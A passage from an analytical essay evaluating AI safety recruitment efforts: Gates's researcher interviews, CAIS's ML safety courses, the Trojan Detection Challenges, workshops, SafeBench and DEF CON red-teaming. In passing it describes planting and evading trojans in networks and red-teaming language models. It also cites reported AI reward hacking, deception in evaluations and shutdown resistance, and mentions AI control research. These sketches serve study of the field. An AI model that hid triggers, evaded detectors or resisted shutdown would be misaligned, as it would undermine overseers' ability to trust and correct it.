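Vael Gates tried the open approach in February and March 2022, interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates selected 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Doctoral students were the largest group. About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

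Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 16 did both.

Of the 55 people with a recorded answer about working on alignment themselves, 13 (24%) were potentially interested, but Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If none of the 42 people without a recorded answer would have been interested, the share falls to 13%. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would want a more specific research question or some incentive. Others said the problem wasn't theirs to address, or that they would need to see examples in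 current systems.

Gates wrote to the participants five or six months later, and 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. In their replies, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (about 12 people, if all 82 answered the question) said the interview had caused them to do something new at work. None of those who acted had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, so stated interest was evidently a poor guide to what people did.

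The follow-up is better evidence than a survey on the day, but it falls far short of showing conversion. The question covered any new action at work, however small. Participants were reporting to the person who had spoken to them, and there was no comparison group. One person classified most of the answers, without blinding. The method is also slow. The conversations took 65 to 97 hours in total, or roughly five to eight hours for each person who reported an action, not counting time to arrange and prepare them.

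More than 80% of participants in the category "near-term safety and related", which included robustness, adversarial learning, privacy and fairness, said at some point that the first argument was valid. This counts against the view that robustness researchers need a discreet approach, but the category also included long-term safety researchers, and Gates warned that the comparisons between fields were too messy to trust. People in computer vision, where much of the work on adversarial attacks began, were less receptive. Participants at higher-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic to the arguments, which is some evidence against the idea that talking plainly about misalignment puts off the most successful academics.

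### Which readings researchers preferred

The wording of an open pitch may matter a good deal. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports how about 28 researchers rated eight readings and talks. The researchers were chosen at random from those with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. They went through the material in a set order, which took about three and a half hours, and rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

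Participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. "More is Different for AI" by Jacob Steinhardt came first, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, although both were popular within effective altruism. In their comments, participants objected to philosophical approaches and to an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

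Gates called the study a small pilot, and small differences in its rankings mean little. Steinhardt's series averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk averaged 5.4. One reader calculated that a gap like this would arise by chance 29% of the time if the true averages were equal. Participants also knew who had written each piece, so their ratings may partly reflect the writers' reputations.

Hendrycks's guess about his audience fits the general pattern, but Gates and Burns did not test his method, because all eight items dealt with advanced AI or alignment in some form and none was a pure robustness problem. The participants' preferences suggest a middle course, in which a technical author names misalignment openly and starts from evidence about real systems. A reader objected that the better-liked pieces tended to put less emphasis on existential risk, and that gentler introductions might lead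 people to work on less relevant topics. Gates and Burns did not measure what participants worked on afterwards.

### Whether the discreet approach is still necessary

Researchers have heard much more about these risks since 2021. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. But only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". People who reacted as he did are missing from the results, and recruiting openly on misalignment might put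 them off too.

A later survey found much less concern when researchers chose their own priorities. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK) reports that only 3% put existential risk first, with similar shares in universities and industry. Most were more interested in who uses present systems and what harm might follow. A larger group worried about controlling or aligning future advanced AI. In another survey of AI experts, Severin Field found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

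These answers are compatible, since a person can think that a danger deserves attention and still rank it well below misinformation. They suggest that a recruiter in 2026 can mention misalignment without putting off most of the audience, so the case for leaving it out is weaker than it was in 2021. The evidence has changed too. Some of Gates's participants wanted examples from current systems, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 could cite reward hacking, deceptive behaviour in evaluations and resistance to shutdown. But people can agree that a problem is real without choosing to work on it. Gates's participants also wanted specific problems that suited their skills, which the familiar-problem strategy is good at supplying.

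### Where the two sides part

The dispute is over four quantities, the most obvious of which is the conversion rate. Supporters of recruiting with familiar problems expect a modest share of a large intake to move on to misalignment once they know the field, while critics expect career commitments to keep nearly everyone working on the familiar problems.

The two sides also disagree about how useful a newcomer's initial work is. If better trojan detectors help to find unintended goals, a competition can succeed without persuading any entrant to switch to alignment research. But an entrant who never changes topic has contributed very little to preventing misalignment if Bensinger is right that the problems differ in kind.

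Counterfactual effect is harder to measure, and it may weaken the case for advertising misalignment openly. The hypothetical competition with 200 participants left six people working on misalignment after two years, three of whom would not have moved into the field otherwise. Suppose an openly advertised programme attracts only 40 people. If 30% switch to the topic and three quarters of those stay, nine are still working on it after two years. But people who answer such an advertisement were probably interested already, and if only a third of the nine needed the programme, it also added three. Counting everyone still in the field would favour the open programme by nine to six, although both had added the same number of people.

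The last quantity is the money and time each approach takes. Prizes can reach hundreds of people at once, while conversations like those Gates held take hours of a well-informed person's time for each researcher. Both sides should also count the people they put off, whether by frightening them at the first meeting or by telling them the real reason too late.

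## What happened to the students of the ML safety courses

If any of these programmes changes what people work on, the change is most likely to show among students, because the courses demand the most of their participants. CAIS has run two courses on ML safety. ML Safety Scholars ran once, in the summer of 2022, and a shorter course, Introduction to ML Safety, replaced it that autumn. Most of the public information about the students comes from Woodside's long and candid retrospective on the Scholars programme.

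### What the Scholars studied

CAIS planned nine weeks of study, but the programme took ten because the final projects needed more time. The table gives the timetable from *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars* with the extra week added.

| Weeks | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Machine learning | Lectures and exercises from an MIT course, or from a doctoral-level course at Carnegie Mellon for students who already knew the basics |
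| 3–5 | Deep learning | Lectures, mostly from the University of Michigan, on neural networks, language and reinforcement learning, with programming assignments |
| 6 | Hazards and robustness | How accidents happen in complex systems, adversarial attacks, rare extreme events |
| 7 | Monitoring and alignment | Anomaly detection, trojans, honest models, aversion to power, machine ethics |
| 8 | Systemic safety and existential risk | Cyberdefence, cooperation between AI systems, the balance between safety and capabilities |
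| 9–10 | Final project | Optional, but students who skipped it received $500 less |

This was about three times the pace of the university courses from which CAIS took the lectures, according to *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*. Each week students handed in assignments, usually with a pass mark of 70%, and joined at least one discussion. They also read published papers, and for most of them wrote a summary and described a strength or weakness that the paper did not mention. Students especially liked this exercise, and several told Woodside that research papers no longer intimidated them. The discussions went less well. CAIS had too few teaching assistants to lead small groups, and some students were in groups where the others switched off their cameras and would not talk.

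The course dealt openly with misalignment. In week five, before the safety lectures began, students read a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. They discussed whether a system trained only to predict text could start making and carrying out plans that its designers did not expect. That week's reading list also included *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In week six they read the argument that robustness research reduces existential risk, then identified the strongest and weakest points made by each side. A question in week three asked them to suggest a way to get more machine learning researchers to do safety-relevant work, and to name its pitfalls.

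ML Safety Scholars taught familiar technical problems together with the reasons for caring about them, so even excellent results would not show whether people who learn only about robustness later become interested in misalignment on their own.

Students also spent less time on safety than CAIS intended. Woodside estimates that they spent about two weeks on it instead of three, because they found deep learning so difficult that it ran over. They spent most of the summer on general skills. Woodside reasonably argues that all kinds of safety research, including conceptual research, require some knowledge of deep learning. But Hendrycks's warning about capabilities externalities applies to teaching as well as research. Companies that build more powerful models want the same skills, so a student who lost interest in safety left the course better qualified for capabilities work.

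### Who took part

More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100. CAIS had announced the programme as one for motivated undergraduates already interested in doing empirical AI safety research. It advertised on the two internet forums and through effective altruism's online courses and local groups. Word of mouth brought in some applicants who did not seem to follow any of these regularly.

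Ninety percent of the graduates had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before they enrolled. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on alignment, or something like it. They knew less about machine learning, which about a third had studied in a university course and 26% had used in a job. Half were in the first or second year of a degree that autumn.

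These graduates were almost the opposite of the people Hendrycks had in mind in 2021. If 90% of the 63 had previous contact with the safety or effective altruism communities, only about six did not. The class was mostly undergraduates, so it is unlikely that all six had worked in machine learning, and even six would be far too few to show how mainstream researchers respond to a safety course.

The idea of conversion is also hard to apply to undergraduates, because most of them had no other research to leave. The programme could still help people who already cared about AI safety become capable of working on it, or get there sooner. This may be a good use of money, but the gain per person could be small. If a student would have entered the field in 2027 and the course brought that forward to 2026, it added one year of work rather than a whole career.

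Most graduates told CAIS that they would not have taken part without the stipend, which is the best evidence that the course changed how anyone spent the summer. Woodside counts more than 30 who were motivated by the subject but could not otherwise have done the programme. He had kept the stipend fairly low to avoid attracting students who could already do research. But the lectures were free online, and CAIS would have released its safety course even without the programme. A student who had to spend that summer in a paid job could have studied the same material in the autumn, although many would probably have given up without the deadlines and teaching assistants.

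### Who left, and who copied

Of the students CAIS admitted, 63 graduated and 41 (39%) dropped out. Some gave more than one reason for leaving. Thirteen cited personal, family or health problems, twelve wanted to spend the time on other things, and eight found the work harder or slower than they expected. Many students told Woodside they had thought the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. Only 47% of the graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the course.

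Woodside estimated that women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times as high as men's, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. Women who dropped out cited other commitments or personal, family or health reasons more often than men did. He thought he should have offered extensions more actively and spent more time following up with students who fell behind, particularly women.

None of the other factors he tested, such as an earlier online course in machine learning or a reading group like AGI Safety Fundamentals, predicted who would drop out or what grades the graduates would get. Students who had read less about safety seem to have coped about as well as the others, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to recruit newcomers. But with roughly 100 students, only a large difference would have shown up, and very few of the students were complete newcomers.

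CAIS suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly one in five of those it admitted. At least two appear to have enrolled with no interest in the subject, intending to copy every assignment and collect the money. CAIS expelled them without payment. Others seem to have copied because they were struggling, often close to a deadline, and one student did not seem to know the rules for programming work. Woodside had assumed that people involved in effective altruism would not plagiarise, but he found no significant relationship between plagiarism and a student's background in the movement. He did not disclose how CAIS detected the copying, so outsiders cannot check the number.

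Only eight of the students who left had plagiarism recorded as a reason, so some of the other 11 suspected of it may have graduated. If they did, a certificate from the programme was not firm proof of skill. Five students said the stipend was their main reason for taking part. Woodside thought this was a minor drawback compared with the benefit of teaching students who could take part only because of the stipend, and he was probably right about a course for undergraduates. But because some students enrol mainly for the money, enrolment in a programme that pays them is weak evidence of interest in its subject.

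### The exit survey

All 63 graduates completed an anonymous survey at the end of the programme. To receive the last part of their stipend, they had to confirm on a separate, named form that they had done so. Because every graduate responded, Woodside avoided the usual problem in course surveys of hearing mainly from people with strong feelings about the course.

The graduates were mostly positive about the programme, and 62% called the deep learning material "very useful". The clearest result was that 44 of the 63 (70%) said the programme had made them think AI safety was more important, while one said it had made them think it was less important. Woodside concluded from the answers about future plans that many students were trying to work in AI safety and that the course had made them more confident in this choice. It made some students want to do safety research less. Woodside did not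 regret this, because many had enrolled to find out whether the work suited them, and finding out at 20 that it doesn't may save someone years.

The result of 44 to 1 is too lopsided to be luck, but it covers only the students who stayed to the end. The share of all 104 students who came to see AI safety as more important is 42% if the course persuaded none of the 41 who left, and 82% if it persuaded all of them. The true figure is probably nearer 42%, since twelve of those who left said they preferred to spend their time on something else.

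The answers also show the direction of each change but not its size. A student who first took AI risk seriously that July counts the same as one who had already read two books on it and became slightly more worried. Many students had read such books, so small changes were probably common. The reading list also favoured the case for concern, and Woodside would now add more of the arguments against it, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace. Some students may have changed their minds again after hearing more of those arguments.

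Because they answered anonymously, the graduates had little reason to flatter CAIS. But they had just given up a summer to the course, and people tend to think well of things they have worked hard at. Many may also have been unsure what had changed their minds. They belonged to clubs and read forums where AI risk was a constant topic, and some would have become more concerned even without the course. Only a comparison group could separate the effect of the course from that of the clubs and forums, and the roughly 350 applicants CAIS turned down could have provided one.

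Woodside also found that first- and second-year undergraduates were more likely than older students to say the course had made them feel suited to AI safety work, while students in the United States were less likely to say so than those elsewhere. It would be unwise to base recruitment policy on these differences, because he found only a few significant results in at least 27 tests (nine survey answers, each compared by gender, year of study and region). At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two.

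### After the summer

Woodside planned the follow-up survey for spring 2023, but the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does not appear to have published any results from it. *AISN #28* (2023), CAIS's review of its year, reports 32 papers by users of its computing cluster and roughly 300 researchers at each of two conference socials, but does not mention the Scholars' later work. CAIS later modelled the programme's benefit using estimates of the students' future careers rather than records of them.

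A survey in spring 2023 would have come too early to find many careers. Students who were in the first two years of a degree in autumn 2022 would typically have finished it between 2024 and 2026, and those who went straight on to a doctorate might not complete it until about 2030. But a survey could have detected research internships, projects with professors or places on more advanced safety programmes, and CAIS could have collected this evidence cheaply.

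The retrospective links to a list of the 63 graduates and their final projects, which is short enough for a researcher to check everyone on it. The researcher could match each person by name, university and year of study, find their papers, theses and job descriptions, and apply the test for misalignment-relevant work to any experiments described there. The count would be too low, because some names are too common to match with confidence and many people in industry don't publish. But it would give a minimum number of graduates who stayed in the field, to replace the current guesses. To estimate the counterfactual effect, the researcher would also have to trace rejected applicants.

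Until someone publishes such a count, the public evidence of lasting effects consists of students' comments from the end of the course. One wrote that the programme "has definitely altered the course of my career". Another thought it had advanced their knowledge of AI safety by at least a year, and a third was planning a reading group on ML safety at their university. Woodside chose these comments because they stood out, so they are probably among the most favourable he received. A student who starts a reading group may also recruit people who never took the course, and a survey of graduates' own careers would miss those recruits.

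### Introduction to ML Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described the successor to the Scholars programme as an abridged version of it. The first cohort met for eight weeks from late September 2022, with at least five hours a week of lectures, reading, written work and discussion. CAIS paid $1,000 to those who completed the course and could legally work in the United States.

The main saving came from leaving out general machine learning. Applicants already had to know deep learning, multivariate calculus, and either linear algebra or basic statistics. The new course took about 40 hours, compared with 300 or more for a Scholar who worked the advertised hours. But a Scholar working 30 to 40 hours a week spent only 60 to 80 hours in total on safety, so the new course gave its students at least half as much time on the subject for less than a quarter of the stipend.

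Like its predecessor, the course covered all four areas of ML safety and the arguments about existential risk. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, CAIS included topics that many people worried about existential risk considered valuable, but left out any that did not yet involve experiments with machine learning. This rule makes sense for a course meant to lead people with machine learning skills into research, though critics such as Soares and Wentworth would object that it excludes much of the work they think matters most.

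The course's entry requirements brought it closer to the audience of the 2021 paper, and non-students could apply. CAIS divided it into an introductory track for people new to AI safety and an advanced track for people who already understood the arguments about existential risk and wanted to start contributing. Only the introductory track was likely to convert many people, so enrolment in each track would be more informative than total enrolment.

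CAIS still advertised largely to people who were already interested. It announced the first cohort on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a notice for a later cohort, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, appeared on the effective altruism movement's website. For the summer cohort, *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* described the target audience as anyone interested in an empirical research career in AI safety. A robustness specialist who had never considered such a career would have been unlikely to see these notices or to think they were meant for her.

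In its review of 2023, CAIS says that the year's two online cohorts together "onboarded" about 100 students, researchers and industry engineers to AI safety. The Scholars programme had hardly reached researchers and engineers, but CAIS does not say how many of the 100 they made up, whether they were new to safety, or what they did next. It is also unclear whether "onboarded" means that people started the course or finished it. If 100 people started and dropped out at the same rate as the Scholars, about 61 would have finished, though a course of five hours a week is probably easier to complete.

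CAIS paid facilitators about $30 an hour to lead weekly discussions, and students could attend in person if someone ran a section at their university. Facilitators needed a strong background in deep learning and enough knowledge of AI safety, for which AGI Safety Fundamentals was sufficient. Lecturers could also use the slides, videos and assignments from the course website without enrolling anybody. This may be the course's largest effect on mainstream students, because they can learn about trojans or proxy gaming in an ordinary university module without first seeking out AI safety. It is also the effect CAIS is least able to measure, since some lecturers who used the materials may never have told CAIS.

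In December 2025 the Center for AI Safety's website still listed Intro to ML Safety, with discussion groups, mentorship and a small stipend, alongside the free online lectures. The listing alone doesn't show that new cohorts were still starting. The center's *AISN #45* (2024) mentioned a different online course, aimed at a much broader audience, in its summary of the year's work on building the field.

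### Later courses

The AI Safety, Ethics and Society course accompanies a textbook of nearly the same name. It had 240 participants in autumn 2024, more than twice as many as the two 2023 cohorts of Intro to ML Safety combined, and a second session ran from February to May 2025. The course is free and non-technical, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #46* (2025) describes participants from many disciplines and countries. Some of them may have gone into AI policy or persuaded colleagues to take the risks seriously. But the course doesn't teach participants to run experiments on neural networks, so its enrolment is very weak evidence about whether machine learning researchers change research topics.

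Some ordinary degree programmes now include technical teaching on AI safety. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists final projects on interpretability, alignment, adversarial robustness and governance. Four students studied subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up hidden traits from data that seem unrelated to them. For example, a fondness for owls can pass from one model to the other through lists of numbers. The project is relevant to misalignment because, if an unwanted goal can spread the same way, a developer might pass it on without any attacker. Students can evidently reach such work within a single term, without years of robustness research first. But these four had chosen a course on AI safety and did the project for a grade, so it is not yet evidence of conversion to alignment research.

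## What happened to the entrants of competitions and workshops

Competitions and workshops attract people the courses mostly missed. Doing well in a contest on neural networks requires knowing how to work with them, and a workshop paper requires some finished research. But organisers learn much less about these people than Woodside did about his students. A course has an application form, weekly assignments and an exit survey, while a competition may have little more than team names and scores.

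### What the Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants to do

For the main task of the 2022 challenge, the organisers trained 3,000 image-recognition networks and planted trojans in half of them, without disclosing the triggers. The networks read handwritten digits, recognised traffic signs, or sorted small photographs into 10 or 100 classes. Each team built a detector using 1,000 networks labelled to show which had trojans, tried it on another 1,000 during development, and was scored on the remaining 1,000.

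A trojan detector takes in an entire network, including the weights it learned in training, and scores how likely it is to contain a trojan. The organisers made detection harder than in most earlier research by starting with clean networks and adding the trojans through further training that kept each altered network as similar as possible to a clean one.

They scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

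Suppose a detector gives three trojaned networks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean networks scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean network, the trojaned network scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing would give about 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. Because only the order of the scores matters, entrants never have to decide what score is high enough to flag a network, though a company screening real networks would have to.

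In two further tasks, every network contained a trojan. Entrants had to predict the label the trigger would produce in one task, and the trigger's position and shape in the other. In a fourth task, entrants submitted altered networks meant to evade the organisers' detectors. The organisers then used one of the best methods from that task to train 1,000 more networks for a final round of detection.

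The contest's rules barred teams from training extra networks, since that would have favoured those with the most computing power. Student teams that could not otherwise take part could apply for $100 of computing credit. Winners had to share their code with the organisers, who checked it.

The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022) lists $10,000 for first place in the main task, $5,000 for first place in each of the other three and $3,000 for the final round, with smaller sums for second and third. First-place teams could also co-author the paper summarising the competition and give a talk at NeurIPS, which may have been worth more to a doctoral student than the money. The organisers could not send money to Russia, but entrants there could still be offered co-authorship and invited to speak.

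### Who entered, and how they won

According to the organisers' summary in the NeurIPS competition proceedings, 193 teams joined and 70 of them submitted predictions or networks. Those 70 teams made 1,210 submissions, about 17 each. Almost two thirds of the teams that joined submitted nothing.

*Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* lists 175 participants in the detection track, 72 for predicting the label, 66 for supplying altered networks and 53 for locating the trigger. A team could enter more than one task, so adding these figures may count some participants more than once.

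The winners did far better than the published detectors that the organisers used as baselines.

| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the trojaned networks | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Predict the trigger's label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round of detection | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

Exness, the team that won the main task, calculated simple statistics from the numbers in each layer of a network and trained simple models to tell networks with trojans from those without. The method surprised the organisers, who had suggested on their website, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, that a highly refined understanding of trojan detection would probably require understanding, on some level, what goes on inside a network. Exness got an almost perfect score without that understanding. Its method was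 clever, but a person could invent it without considering why a system might hide something.

Most winning entries also used different methods for different kinds of network, an approach better suited to a contest with a fixed set of networks than to a search for an unknown danger.

In the fourth task, entrants scored higher the further they lowered the performance of the organisers' detectors, even below 50%. But a detector that is wrong more often than chance becomes useful once someone reverses its answers. Entrants therefore had a reason to pursue a score that no longer matched what the organisers wanted, like the boat in the racing game. The organisers reported the flaw and found that the winning methods beat the baselines even after they allowed for it.

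Entrants could have learned about the wider concern from the website. Under the heading "Why participate?", it described trojans as the closest modern analogue of a treacherous turn, and another passage linked to CAIS's lectures. The organisers therefore did not conceal their purpose, but entrants could skip these passages, and the scoring did not depend on having read them. The later summary paper mostly presents trojans as a security problem.

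Nobody knows how many of the 70 teams reached the second step in the path to conversion, learning why the organisers cared. One question on the registration form about earlier research and another at the end about the treacherous turn would have given a rough answer.

### The 2023 edition for language models

For the second edition, the organisers replaced image classifiers with large language models. In the detection track, entrants had to find the triggers for trojans that the organisers had planted in the models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes a model with thousands of trojans, while CodaLab (2023), which hosted the rankings, puts the number in the hundreds. In a new red-teaming track, entrants tried to make a model produce specific undesirable behaviour that it had been trained to avoid. Each track had separate contests for a smaller and a larger model so that teams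 with less computing power could take part.

This brought the work closer to misalignment in one respect, because language models can write plans and give false answers, which a network that labels traffic signs cannot. A person who has spent three months working with a language model has skills that research on deception requires. But both tracks still depended on an outsider, who either planted the triggers or tried to provoke the model. Under the test for misalignment-relevant papers, this kind of red teaming does not count and the trojan work remains borderline.

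Total registrations rose from 366 to 616 between the two editions, while the prize pool fell from $50,000 to $30,000. In the second edition, the two trojan contests listed 188 and 121 participants, and the two red-teaming contests listed 179 and 128. Many people may have registered for several contests, so the number of individual entrants may have grown more slowly than registrations. The largest single contest grew only from 175 participants to 188. Some of the growth may also reflect the wide interest in language models in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT between the two editions.

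Mazeika (2023) told entrants in *TDC 2023 Update*, sent to their mailing list, that the first-place teams had described their methods at NeurIPS on 16 December and that a summary paper would appear in the next year's proceedings. The first edition of the competition had a similar list. A follow-up survey a year or two later would have taken the organisers an afternoon, although many entrants would probably have ignored it.

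### The ML Safety Workshop and its prizes for risk analyses

The workshop at NeurIPS on 9 December 2022 was more open about its purpose. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* describes it as, to the organisers' knowledge, the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks. The call for papers covered all four areas of ML safety. An author could submit work on stopping a system from pursuing unintended subgoals or making it easier for people to correct, but could also submit work on resisting attackers. The workshop therefore combined the two recruiting strategies, and its total attendance is weak evidence for either.

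*Robustness* in particular covered a good deal of ordinary computer vision. One of the first results summarised in *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* (2022), a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, was about how well people recognise images.

CAIS set aside half of the $100,000 in awards for authors who added an appendix analyzing existential risk. That half equaled the entire prize pool of the 2022 trojan challenge. No other method used at these events paid entrants to connect their research to existential risk.

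*X-Risk Analysis* supplied a form for this kind of appendix, and *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which did not win a workshop prize, contains a completed example. The form's questions cover how the work is intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI, which hazards it affects directly, and which contributing causes it affects indirectly. The forecasting paper's answer is that better predictions could improve institutions' decisions, which would lower the risk of a conflict that might speed up the use of AI in weapons.

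The answer is sensible, but it has nothing to do with misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal nobody intended. Existential risk is broader than misalignment, so an author could write a good analysis without discussing misalignment. According to a note above the answers, no single response determines whether a paper is relevant. Anyone who wanted to count the analyses as evidence of interest in misalignment would have to read them first.

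Timing also limited the effect, because authors usually write an appendix after finishing their experiments, when the analysis can change only their next project. A researcher could test for such a change by comparing the next few papers of authors who wrote an analysis with those of authors who submitted to the same workshop without one. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because those who chose to write an analysis were probably more interested in the subject from the start.

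The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists the workshop among its past projects on its web page, but doesn't report there what research the authors did later. To estimate the benefits of the workshop and the challenge, CAIS relied on what people familiar with the programmes believed about how entrants' research might have changed.

### The social, and the workshops that came before

David Krueger and Orpheus Lummis hosted the ML Safety Social at NeurIPS 2022 (Trustworthy ML Resources, *NeurIPS 2022*, 2022). It lasted two hours. Guests could request individual meetings with each other, and *ML Safety Social NeurIPS 2022* (2022) invited them to meet "peers who may have read your papers or authors you've read".

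Socials are cheap to run, and a conversation with the right person can change a career, but these events leave almost no record. Guests did not have to submit anything, and CAIS counted everyone who stayed for more than five minutes in its estimates. The count therefore does not distinguish guests who found a collaborator from those who came for the food. CAIS would have learned far more from a guest list with permission to follow up a year later.

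The earlier workshops might be a better place to look for lasting effects. The three on reliable machine learning in 2016 and 2017, and the ICLR workshop on safe machine learning in 2019, took place when few conferences offered anything similar. A researcher who first came across reward hacking at one of them had fewer other places to hear of it, so the workshop would deserve more of the credit if they later changed topic. Enough time has also passed that a doctoral student who presented at ICML in 2016 could have finished the degree, worked for several years and supervised students of their own.

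Tracing the people who wrote the 29 papers from NIPS 2016 would take one person about a week. The main difficulty would be telling newcomers from people who were already worried about advanced AI, since the organisers had reason to invite both.

Researchers who studied attacks on machine learning had many other venues. *Related Workshops*, a list from the ICLR 2023 BANDS workshop on trojans, includes events on computer security at NeurIPS in 2017, security and privacy at ICML in 2019, and adversarial attacks on vision systems in 2020 and 2021. NeurIPS 2022 also had a separate workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, so an author with a finished robustness paper that autumn could have presented it somewhere even without a CAIS workshop.

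This weakens any claim that the workshop produced the papers it accepted. Authors at the other robustness workshops would make a useful comparison group, because they had similar skills and interests but no prize for writing about existential risk. If authors at the ML Safety Workshop later moved to misalignment research more often, that would deserve attention, but it would not prove that the workshop caused the difference. Authors who chose an event about existential risk may already have been leaning that way.

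### SafeBench and public red teaming

CAIS also ran competitions that gave entrants more freedom. In 2022 it offered three best-paper awards at ECCV, a computer vision conference, for research on robustness to attacks that go beyond tiny changes to an image. The awards addressed a weakness that Hendrycks and his colleagues had identified in the field, but winners could meet the terms without ever working on anything other than robustness.

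SafeBench was a competition for new benchmarks. Its advertised prizes totalled up to $500,000 when Schellaert (2022) mentioned it to a mailing list of AI testing specialists in *What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)*. The competition that CAIS concluded in April 2025 offered $250,000, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

Nearly 100 submissions competed for $250,000, an average of about $2,500 each. A good benchmark can take several people months to build, so few teams would have started one for that sum alone. Some may have adjusted a project they already had in mind, and the hope of winning $50,000 and some recognition could have persuaded others to finish one. Entrants who were already building benchmarks would have made them anyway, perhaps with a different emphasis.

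An organiser could report either one or two of the three winners already classified as relevant to misalignment, depending on whether trojans count. Poser is the clearest case, but it shows only what its creators were working on when they entered. If they were already studying deception, the prize paid them for that work but did not draw them into it.

A winning benchmark can still lead people who never entered the competition to do alignment research. If other researchers try to improve their scores on Poser, they will be doing work relevant to misalignment, whatever their motives. Counting the papers that run experiments on each winning benchmark would measure this effect better than tracing eight teams.

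Public red-teaming contests reach many more people, but for a much shorter time. At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. They produced more than 17,000 conversations, about eight each, on 21 topics ranging from misinformation to human rights. Winners received a graphics processor, a type of chip used to train neural networks.

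The organisers grouped the problems under factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. People can learn a lot about a model's faults from eight conversations, but hardly enough to begin research on them, and most of these faults do not involve a model with goals of its own. The contest was a way to find weaknesses before the public did, so it would be unfair to call it a failure because few of its 2,244 participants took up alignment research. It would also be wrong to count them all as people it brought into the field.

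By 2026, safety workshops had become routine at ICML and NeurIPS. Authors who submit to them may have read about deceptive models in a newspaper, studied them in a course or come across them at work, so the growth in workshops does not show which earlier events, if any, persuaded people to do safety research.

### Tracing the winners

Winners are the easiest entrants to follow because the organisers published some of their names. It matters whether each winner already worked on the subject when they won, and whether the experiments in any later paper pass the test for misalignment-relevant work.

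Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won a best-paper award at the ML Safety Workshop. All four belonged to the same research group at the University of Oxford, according to the university's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Their paper was about side effects in reinforcement learning, the problem that *Concrete Problems* illustrated with the robot and the vase. The four researchers measured how much a system's actions changed its surroundings and penalised large changes, while still letting it complete the task.

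This paper passes the test because the damage would occur without any attacker. All four were therefore doing misalignment-relevant work before they received the award, so none of them counts as a conversion from outside the field. Skalse had been doing such work for years, having co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which examined how a trained system might acquire goals that differ from its training objective. Griffin and Abate later co-wrote *Games for AI Control* (2024), a paper on getting useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its users. At least two of the four therefore continued to work on misalignment.

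The winners of the trojan challenge were more varied. The PurdueRutgers team, which came second in predicting the trigger's label and in locating the trigger, already specialised in trojans. It built its entries from two detectors that researchers at Purdue and Rutgers had published, and members of the same group had written one of the organisers' baselines in 2019.

IUB, which shared the perfect score in the final round, appears to have come from Indiana University. Researchers there also took part in TrojAI, which American government researchers set up in 2019. TrojAI was also a contest on trojan detection, so anyone who moved from it to this one was still working on the same problem.

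The Exness team looks more like the kind of newcomer the strategy is meant to attract. Roman Smirnov, who co-wrote the summary, listed an address at Exness, an online trading company. If his teammates also worked in finance, the team brought skills from a field with no obvious tie to AI safety and beat academic teams in the academics' own subject. But people in such jobs often publish nothing, so a search for later papers might not show whether they changed careers or returned to finance.

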